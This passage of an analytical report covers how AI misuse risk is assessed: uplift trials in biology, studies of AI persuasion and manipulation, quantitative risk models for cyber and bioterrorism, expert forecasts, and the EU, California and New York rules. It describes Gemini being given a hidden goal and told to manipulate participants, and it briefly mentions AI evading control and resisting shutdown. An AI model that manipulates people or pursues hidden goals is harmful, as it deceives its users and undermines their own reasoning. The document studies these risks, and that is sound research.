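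Experiments with computer-based tasks have found far more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to Scale Labs, which took part in the study, the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The laboratory trial used different tasks and models, so the gap between 4 and 1.4 is not a precise measure, but it suggests that much of the help AI gives on computer-based problems does not carry over to laboratory experiments.

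In Anthropic's tests on a virus reconstruction task, which Vaccaro and colleagues include in their list, the uplift ratio rose from 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Laboratory uplift may have risen too, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

Since human trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and reserving trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. This would save time if the predictions were reliable, but the prediction method would have to be fitted to the results of earlier trials, and there are few good ones. Specialists and experienced forecasters also predicted the results of this trial badly, expecting completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

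Repeating the same trial regularly would be slower but more trustworthy, and Active Site says it is committed to doing so. Since most novices now have a chatbot, a developer that wants to know what its new model adds should also include a comparison group that uses last year's model.

### Novices or trained scientists

Hong and colleagues tested novices, whereas the five biological cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved trained scientists. Testing novices was reasonable because case reports tend to miss them, but the trial can't show how much AI helps someone with a laboratory, colleagues and years of practice.

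Companies' own thresholds call for evidence about both groups. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help for novices making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The internet group in the laboratory trial approximates that baseline fairly well. One criterion for the "Critical" threshold is that a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Trials with undergraduates cannot show whether a model meets that criterion.

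The published trials of physical laboratory work have concentrated on novices, which largely supports some critics' complaint that this research neglects experienced people, who need less help to become dangerous. The complaint is less true of research on planning on paper. OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 experts with doctorates as well as 50 students, and the experts gained more from the model, though the differences were not statistically significant. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists with a model scored 0.64 on virology and planning tasks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully viable.

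The uplift ratio can understate how much experts matter. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, and a scientist's from 20% to 30%. The ratio is 4 for the novice and 1.5 for the scientist. But AI adds 10 percentage points to the scientist's chance of success and only 0.3 to the novice's, so novices would contribute more of the added risk only if they made over 33 attempts for every one by a scientist. The choice of which group to study in the next expensive trial should therefore depend on how often each group makes attempts, which can be estimated only roughly from the historical record.

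An expert trial would also need different measures. Scientists may be able to complete a basic task without AI, so the success rate would show no uplift even if the model saved them months. Researchers could instead measure how long they take, how many colleagues they need, or how well they work outside their own speciality. To test Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, a team of recent PhDs could attempt a harmless project that normally requires a world-leading specialist, with and without a model. Such a trial would be expensive. It would also be harder to make safe, because a realistic project for experts resembles weapons research more closely than cell culture does, and publishing the details could help people who want to build weapons.

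### Contests of persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can try to change people's minds about ordinary political questions without much risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something neutral.

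The human persuaders included champion debaters and laypeople who had qualified through a four-round tournament. Both groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes compared with the neutral chat.

| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI models | about 13 |
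| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |

Coaching, in which debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, didn't significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without these restrictions and about 12 with them, so its advantage probably comes from the quantity of information it provides. Accuracy seemed to matter little, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

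In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. This shows that the effect extends to actions, though the action here cost people at most £1.

Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Among those who replied in the first three experiments, the AI's effect, produced by about fifteen minutes of text, had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

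These experiments compare AI with people, whereas an uplift trial compares people with and without AI. They show that a campaign could replace skilled persuaders with a model, at least in text, but not that it could find an audience. Participants were paid to hold the conversation, while a political campaign or a propagandist must first persuade somebody to reply. In the Russian tweets that OpenAI traced, the size of an account's following seemed to matter most. The experiments also used strangers, but the dating-app network in Anthropic's case reports depended on relationships that its users believed in.

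### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Google DeepMind has focused on manipulation, which it distinguishes from persuasion in general. A manipulator bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group. With the other, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

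The researchers then offered participants a chance to act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or risking part of a bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned this afterwards. This limited the harm, but it also meant nobody faced the consequences of a bad investment or a useless treatment.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Developers could therefore misjudge a model's influence if they rely on counting manipulative phrases, or miss how often it uses manipulative tactics if they measure only its influence.

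The model changed more minds than the cards on several measures in finance, but did much worse in health. The weaker health result may be partly due to the cards for those topics, which were unusually persuasive. Results from India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. The studies show that a model with a hidden goal can influence people and that it sometimes manipulates them. They are less informative about how much of the influence comes from the manipulation, because the measure of success counts every change of mind, including changes due to good arguments.

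### Whether persuasion belongs on the list

OpenAI's earlier framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release.

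Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests involving human participants. It kept the category in version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 2026 in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

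In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails, but the later experiments are relevant to most of them. They make it harder to argue that persuasion can't be measured. They also make it harder to argue that nothing about AI persuasion is new, since models now persuade better than experts and can hold any number of conversations at once. The criterion that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable is a better reason to exclude persuasion, because most of the change in attitudes faded within months and people can hear the other side in the meantime. Elections are an exception, because the effect has to last only until people vote.

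The severity criterion is the largest obstacle. Neither set of experiments shows how persuasion could plausibly lead to the mass casualties or vast economic damage that OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. A manipulated election could be a disaster for a country without obviously meeting that definition. Google DeepMind's definition of the capability, by contrast, concerns changes in belief and behaviour. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as severe harm, and a more precise estimate of persuasion wouldn't settle it.

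Evidence could still narrow the factual part. Field studies could measure how often people agree to talk to a political chatbot, and whether repeated conversations keep the persuasive effect from fading. Researchers could also test influence in long relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found that users' false beliefs grew over dozens of exchanges. On present evidence, OpenAI has a defensible case for leaving persuasion off a list of catastrophic risks. It has a weaker case for ending the tests, because monitoring after release can find a propaganda network but can't measure how much each conversation changes a person's views.

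## Combining the evidence to rank scenarios

A developer that wants to decide which scenarios to test first can't directly compare a trial of novices with a history of failed plots. It needs a risk model, a calculation that breaks a harm into parts and estimates the likelihood and size of each. The simplest has three terms:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

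The marginal risk, or the harm that AI adds, is the difference between the results with and without the AI model.

Estimates of attempt rates come mainly from historical records, estimates of success rates from experiments with volunteers, and estimates of the harm per success from past attacks, outbreaks and victims' losses. If an attack has never happened, the historical record gives only an upper limit on its rate.

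### A ranking that turns on the attempt rate

This table compares a common crime with a rare disaster, using two attempt rates for the disaster. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Extortion | Mass attack, frequent attempts | Mass attack, rare attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Success without AI | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Success with AI | 3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
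| Harm per success | $100,000 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly harm without AI | $20 million | $200 million | $2 million |
| Yearly harm with AI | $30 million | $600 million | $6 million |
| Harm that AI adds | $10 million | $400 million | $4 million |

With two attempts a year, the mass attack adds 40 times as much harm as extortion. With one attempt every 50 years, it adds less than half as much harm as extortion, although the model's effect on an attacker's chance of success is the same. The two scenarios add equal harm when the mass attack is attempted once every 20 years.

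We can't tell from the historical record which side of that line we are on. The two known private efforts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon are consistent with anything from one effort every five years to one every 145 years. With the other numbers in the table, AI would add about $41 million a year at the higher rate and about $1.4 million a year at the lower one.

An analyst who is unsure of the rate should average the results for the possible rates, weighted by their probability, rather than use only the more likely one. Suppose she gives the rare rate a 95% chance and the frequent rate a 5% chance. The average is 0.95 × $4 million + 0.05 × $400 million, or about $24 million, so the mass attack still ranks above extortion, as it would if she gave the frequent rate only a 2% chance. Someone who finds the historical record reassuring can therefore still reasonably rank a mass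 attack first. But the ranking may depend on whether a small probability is 1% or 2%, which nobody can measure.

AI can change the number of attempts too. If it also doubled the number of extortion attempts, it would add $40 million a year instead of $10 million.

### Chains of steps

A single probability of success doesn't show the separate steps an attacker has to complete. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled those steps to compare the biological risk from many poorly resourced people with the risk from a few powerful organisations. Their model has many weak actors and very few strong ones, and an actor's chance of completing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. The steps are independent, so an actor's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step.

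Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 amateurs and ten state laboratories each attempt an attack once, and that each amateur has a 10% chance of completing any given step, while each laboratory has a 90% chance. If the attack takes one step, we should expect 1,000 successes by amateurs and nine by laboratories. With three steps, we should expect 10 and about 7, and with six, 0.01 and about 5. Adding steps reduces the amateurs' chance of success far more, so powerful actors are the likelier source of an attack with many steps, even though they are vastly outnumbered. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same conclusion, and warns that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls.

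In this model, when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step also limits actors most. An amateur with a 90% chance of completing each of five steps and a 1% chance of completing the sixth has an overall chance of about 0.6%. An AI model that made the five easier steps certain would raise his overall chance only to 1%, while one that raised the hardest step from 1% to 10% would raise it to about 6%. A developer could therefore find large uplift on the five easier steps and still know little about the overall risk.

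A forum essay, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, attributes most of the risk to people with few resources. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. This view is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's model if AI removes steps or makes the hardest one much easier. The claim about motivation is harder to support because people who never tried left no record.

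In practice, steps are often not independent, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Suppose half of attackers succeed at a first step and half at a second. If the steps are independent, 25% complete both, but if 90% of those who pass the first also pass the second, 45% do. An analyst should therefore ask for the chance of success at each step among people who completed the previous ones.

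### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models that require this. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, did most of the work. The team modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and measured harm as expected yearly losses in dollars. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker, which gave them four factors to estimate.

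For each scenario, they first used sources such as police data, security companies' reports and past cases to estimate the risk without useful AI, and had an expert review the estimate. They then divided the attack into tactics from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and assumed an attacker has to succeed at every one.

To account for AI, the researchers linked the factors in their risk model to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. An expert assumes that an AI model can complete a particular task and all easier ones, then estimates how much this would help an attacker at a given step, or how many more people would attempt the attack. Once experts have done this for tasks of increasing difficulty, the risk model can convert a new AI model's benchmark score into an estimate of risk.

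The estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, which has ten factors. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each factor at each of five levels of difficulty, and each estimate included a best guess, a range and a level of confidence. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken far too long, so the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

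A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Many runs together gave a spread of possible losses. Using one expert per run preserved the effect of consistent pessimism, because a pessimistic expert's high estimates were all multiplied together.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased expected losses, with the largest proportional increase for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. A developer that measured only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss the additional attackers and the larger losses.

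Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware against large companies. In its explanations, Claude mentioned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long tail of high values lowers an average even when the best guess stays the same, so at least part of the fall is probably an artefact of these ranges. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 also makes it hard to believe that AI mainly hindered spies.

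On the ransomware scenario, which both Claude and the human experts estimated, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's. Claude may therefore have underestimated the risk in the scenarios that only it estimated.

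The human experts also gave some odd estimates. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

All the models assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. This assumption is reasonable for deciding what to test, because a developer needs to know how much harm its safeguards have to prevent, but it would exaggerate the risk of a product whose safeguards work.

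### Asking experts about an epidemic

Forecasters have far less data on engineered epidemics than on cybercrime, where attacks happen regularly and can be counted. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarised a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI models achieved certain results in early 2026, and if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards.

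| Condition | Experts' median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include keeping the weights of frontier models private and stopping users from getting around restrictions. Together with DNA screening, they would remove about 90% of the increase in risk. If the experts are right, a developer deciding what to test should give its safeguards at least as much attention as the model's capabilities.

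The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A model that enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus would seem far more dangerous than one that did well on written questions, yet the experts' median risk estimate for it is slightly lower. The experts may have taken good performance on the written questions as a sign of many other abilities. They may also have found it difficult to estimate a probability under an unfamiliar condition.

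The participants' forecasts of AI progress proved wrong within months. Most expected AI to match the top team on the virology test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the average score of experts tested in their own specialities.

Taken literally, the survey then implied that the risk for 2028 was already 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists almost the same question after o3's result, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and the question included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. Even so, people seem to raise their risk estimates less once a capability has arrived than others did when it was hypothetical. Conditional forecasts are therefore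 a poor basis for setting a company's thresholds years in advance.

Righetti tried to make the reasoning behind such numbers visible. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers an attack by one person or a very small group and divides the risk into six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
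- the share who would still be caught or stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He then supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no such increase in ability with mid-2025 models, so these estimates assume a capability that public trials have not yet shown.

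In Righetti's model, the number of people who could carry out such an attack grows elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic grows sevenfold. One reason for the difference is his assumption that a biologist with a doctorate is several times as likely to try as a science graduate. A critic who disagrees can change that number and see how the result changes, but couldn't do this with a survey that asked only for the final probability.

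### False precision and shared mistakes

An estimate such as 1% a year can look much more certain than it is. Righetti's 90% range for expected yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. In the later survey, the middle half of answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Both teams publish the numbers anyway because they help experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may have estimates that differ by a factor of 100 without noticing. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants, which defenders of these methods can cite as a precedent. The precedent supports careful questioning of experts, but estimating the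 risk from attackers differs from estimating the risk of equipment failure because attackers can change their plans when defences improve.

Ranking scenarios requires less precision than forecasting their harm. If AI adds between $1 million and $5 million of harm in one scenario and between $50 million and $500 million in another, the developer can rank the second higher even though both ranges are wide. If the ranges mostly overlap, the developer should treat the scenarios as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as which is cheaper to test.

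Asking more experts reduces error substantially only when they make different mistakes. If nine experts are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, the typical error of their average is a third of one expert's. If every pair of experts has errors with a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is about 75% of one expert's, and a panel of 100 would reduce it only to 71%.

The two biology surveys suggest that shared errors are common. In the first, most participants were wrong in the same direction about the virology test. In the second, the medians of all three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory with AI. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% when only 5.2% succeeded. Together, the surveys suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult questions and overestimated how much the answers would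 help a beginner. These two errors would partly cancel out in a risk estimate, but only by luck.

Agreement is also weak evidence when people have seen one another's answers. Parry and colleagues report that estimates of the outbreak risk moved much closer together after participants learned the trial's results and saw the group's forecasts. Participants converged partly because they learned from the trial, but some may also have deferred to the group. Righetti's 11 reviewers gave medians similar to his own, but they were commenting on his analysis, which may have anchored them. The five experts Claude invented all drew on the same model's training, so their agreement is even weaker evidence.

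Researchers can test forecasters on questions whose answers can be checked, then give more weight to the more accurate forecasters. Among the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory results, the median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% among all forecasters. This check is useful, but skill at predicting the results of an eight-week trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

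### Scenarios that nobody modelled

A risk model can rank only the scenarios it includes. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, and even a systematic method misses some. Murray and colleagues started with many combinations of attackers, targets and methods, and kept those that were common in the past, realistic, distinct from one another and likely to involve some help from AI. They excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure, for example, because amateurs generally can't carry them out.

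This is sensible for describing today's risks, but it can exclude the cases where AI matters most. If a new AI model enabled amateurs to attack a power station, none of the nine risk models would cover it. Righetti acknowledges a similar limit in his report, which covers only lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. He says that states and weapons such as anthrax need separate analysis.

Murray and colleagues' list is public, which gives it an advantage over a private list because outsiders can see what is missing and propose a tenth model. But outsiders also tend to think of scenarios that resemble past ones. The Yemeni group that used Claude to write rocket software, for example, probably wouldn't have been on many lists made in advance. A developer should therefore reserve some of its testing budget for open-ended exploration and for odd cases that its investigators find, even when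 the risk model ranks them low or omits them.

Models can also leave out kinds of harm. The cyber models express all harm in dollars, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can cause psychological harm, physical harm and deaths. A ranking in dollars may put a fraud against a bank above the sexual blackmail of hundreds of teenagers.

### How much extra weight to give a disaster

Even with perfect estimates, someone has to decide how to compare many small harms with one enormous harm. Multiplying probability by size is one choice, though it may seem neutral. It treats a certain loss of $10 million as equal to a one in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion.

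In the illustrative example with rare attempts, AI adds 100 successful extortions a year and 0.00004 successful mass attacks a year, or one every 25,000 years. Each mass attack does a million times as much damage as an extortion, so the expected harm from the added mass attacks equals that of 40 extortions a year, and extortion ranks first. However, the developer might believe that a loss a million times as large is four million times as bad, because a society can recover from many small losses more easily than from one that overwhelms its hospitals or its government. If so, the added mass attacks are equivalent to 160 extortions a year and rank first.

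No experiment could show whether the right multiplier is one million or four million. Research can show how well societies recover from disasters, but people who agree about that may still disagree about how much definite harm to accept today to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Limiting a framework to severe harms already involves making this choice, because small extortions assessed one by one never qualify, however many there are. There is a good argument for consulting the public about the choice, because many people will bear the consequences.

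The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to consult the public about AI risks. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" by choosing between two endings at a time. Each ending's score depended on how often people chose it. The organisers wrote 92 endings and participants added 44. OpenAI agreed in advance to attend a discussion with participants and respond to the results.

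Participants cared more about how society handles risks than about any particular risk. The three highest-ranked categories were oversight, understanding and governance. Misuse came next, ahead of other specific risks such as inaccurate answers and advanced AI systems taking over. The highest-scoring statement was a concern about relying too much on something people don't understand. The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants, which suggests that a poll limited to the organisers' own list would have missed what people cared about most.

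The exercise provides little evidence about severity. Its misuse category included weapons, scams and misinformation, so a high score doesn't show whether people feared rare mass killings or common fraud. The organisers also surveyed only Americans, about seven months after ChatGPT's launch, and opinions may well have changed since. To learn how much weight people give to a disaster, a developer would have to ask them about the trade-off directly, for example whether they would rather prevent 100 extortions a year or a one in 25,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack. Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording, so the developer would need to word them in several ways and give people time to discuss them.

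The results are relevant to deciding what to test, even without a question about trade-offs. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended evaluating overreliance, monitoring models after release, and sharing data on how people use them. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. But it had promised only to consider the results, and the process did not require it to change any tests.

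### When another test could change a decision

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change what the developer does. Suppose a safeguard would prevent all the harm that AI adds through mass attacks, but would cost $50 million a year in lost sales and refused help to legitimate users. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that attempts are rare, in which case the safeguard would prevent $4 million of harm a year, and a 10% chance that they are frequent, in which case it would prevent $400 million. On average it would prevent 0.9 × $4 million + 0.1 × $400 million, or $43.6 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so a developer going by expected harm alone would not adopt it.

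Suppose a study could reveal the true attempt rate. There is a 10% chance that it would show frequent attempts, in which case the developer would adopt the safeguard and society would gain $350 million a year after costs. The study is therefore worth up to 10% of that, or $35 million for each year the decision lasts. A real study would be worth less because it could be wrong or arrive too late.

If the safeguard cost only $1 million, the developer should adopt it whichever rate is right, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision. The same is true if it cost $500 million, because the developer would reject it at either rate. Uncertainty about a risk therefore justifies more research only if the findings could change the decision.

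We can use the same reasoning to decide which term to investigate. If attempts are known to be rare, the $50 million safeguard pays for itself only if AI adds at least 2.5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, compared with 0.2 in the example. A capability evaluation that might raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 points wouldn't change the decision, but a study of would-be attackers might.

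Parry and colleagues collected the kind of information a developer needs for this judgement. They asked participants how their estimates of the outbreak risk would change if someone repeated the laboratory trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. The actual result of the first trial had changed participants' estimates much less. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 left their estimates unchanged, 26 lowered them and nine raised them.

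A repeat of the trial could change the decision of a company that would restrict its model at a risk of 0.5%. But after seeing the first result, participants expected only about 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, so they thought a result large enough to change the decision was unlikely. The company shouldn't rely too much on that expectation, because forecasters have predicted both AI progress and the first trial badly.

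Several companies have already added safeguards because they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. If another trial found uplift, it would confirm what these companies already assume. The trial would still be worth running if a reassuring result would lead them to relax restrictions on legitimate biologists, or if an alarming one would lead them to delay a release. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on testing whether the safeguards stop a determined user.

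## Who holds the evidence and what rules require of it

No organisation has all the evidence a risk model needs. AI companies hold the usage records and most of the case files on misuse, police and intelligence services know about plots they stopped quietly, and universities and non-profits run many of the trials with volunteers. Laws and company policies determine how much of this evidence a developer has to consult when it assesses a model, and how much anyone else can check.

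### Evidence other than tests in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Most major developers have signed a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are law. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) calls the code the path of least resistance. Its safety and security chapter is unusually explicit about evidence that doesn't come from testing a model.

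Signatories begin by identifying the systemic risks a model could pose. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, taking into account serious incidents and what they have learned from monitoring similar models. If a company found, as Anthropic did, that users were writing guidance software for rockets, it would have a reason to add a risk to its list.

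For each risk, signatories then write scenarios describing how it could lead to harm. The code largely lets each company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so two signatories could both comply while describing the same attacker very differently.

After that, they gather what the code calls "model-independent information". The suggested methods include literature reviews, analysis of past incidents, expert interviews or panels, forecasts, and surveys or consultations with the public. If the scenario is a novice who wants a known biological agent, a company could use START's records to estimate how often people attempt such attacks, and ask virologists where a beginner would get stuck. But the methods are only examples, and the company judges how deeply to search, so one that read a few papers and consulted nobody could argue that it had complied. The forecasts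 mentioned in the code concern trends such as computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which help predict what models will be able to do but not how many people will misuse them.

Signatories combine this information with model evaluations to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They would use an attempt rate at this step, although the code also allows estimates in words.

Signatories continue to monitor their models after release, by methods such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. They also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within ten days if somebody has died. Under the code, independent evaluators get free access to the models for research on these risks, but they have no similar right to usage records. Without those records, they can't check a company's count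 of malicious users, though they can repeat its capability tests.

### Fifty deaths or a threat to civilisation

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must explain the thresholds they use to judge a model's capabilities, but the law has no equivalent of the European list of other evidence. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with their own definition of "critical harm". Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

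| Source of the definition | People killed or badly hurt | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure; existential threats or destabilised global systems | No figure |

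These thresholds affect how much an assessment can rely on past attacks. The Tokyo subway attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, so it would probably pass California's casualty threshold. An assessment at that threshold can use it and a few other attacks of that size as direct evidence. No private group has ever carried out an attack on the scale that Anthropic has in mind, so an assessment at Anthropic's threshold has to extrapolate from much smaller events.

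California's definition is narrow in other ways. The harm must come from a single incident, so a million small frauds would not count, whatever they cost in total. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. A billion-dollar hack by an AI agent under a criminal's close direction would seem to meet none of these conditions. This exclusion matters because people still chose the targets in many of the operations Anthropic has described.

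Anthropic states in its February 2026 Risk Report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Other companies also list the risks they select separately from those regulators select for them. Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and calls the gap between the two lists the "safety differential". He identifies measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost as four filters that determine which risks remain in the companies' own frameworks, and calls a risk that fails them an "orphan".

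Maynard's main example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the separate framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators, where the company describes its approach as exploratory. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and attributes the change to the rules in California and the EU. The European code is probably the main reason, because it names manipulation as a compulsory risk and California's definition doesn't mention it. The episode shows that a law can put a subject back on a company's list, but not that the company then studies it well.

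Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, made a broader comparison, using four categories of risk.

| Risk | Company policies | SB 53 and RAISE Act | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Unintended behaviour by AI systems | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Theft or tampering | Full | Full | Full |
| Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI | Partial | None | Partial |

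To check their categories, Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 newest entries in the AI Incident Database. Every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm fitted one of the categories. The check is sensible but easy to pass, because "intentional misuse" will fit almost any deliberate harm. It doesn't cover developers' hardest choices, which are about which attackers and methods to test within each category. It also excludes small harms, which are often the first sign of a new kind of misuse.

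### Observed use in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's February report assesses all the company's models together, including those used only internally. For each of four threats, the report rates the risk Anthropic adds beyond the risk from other developers, and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

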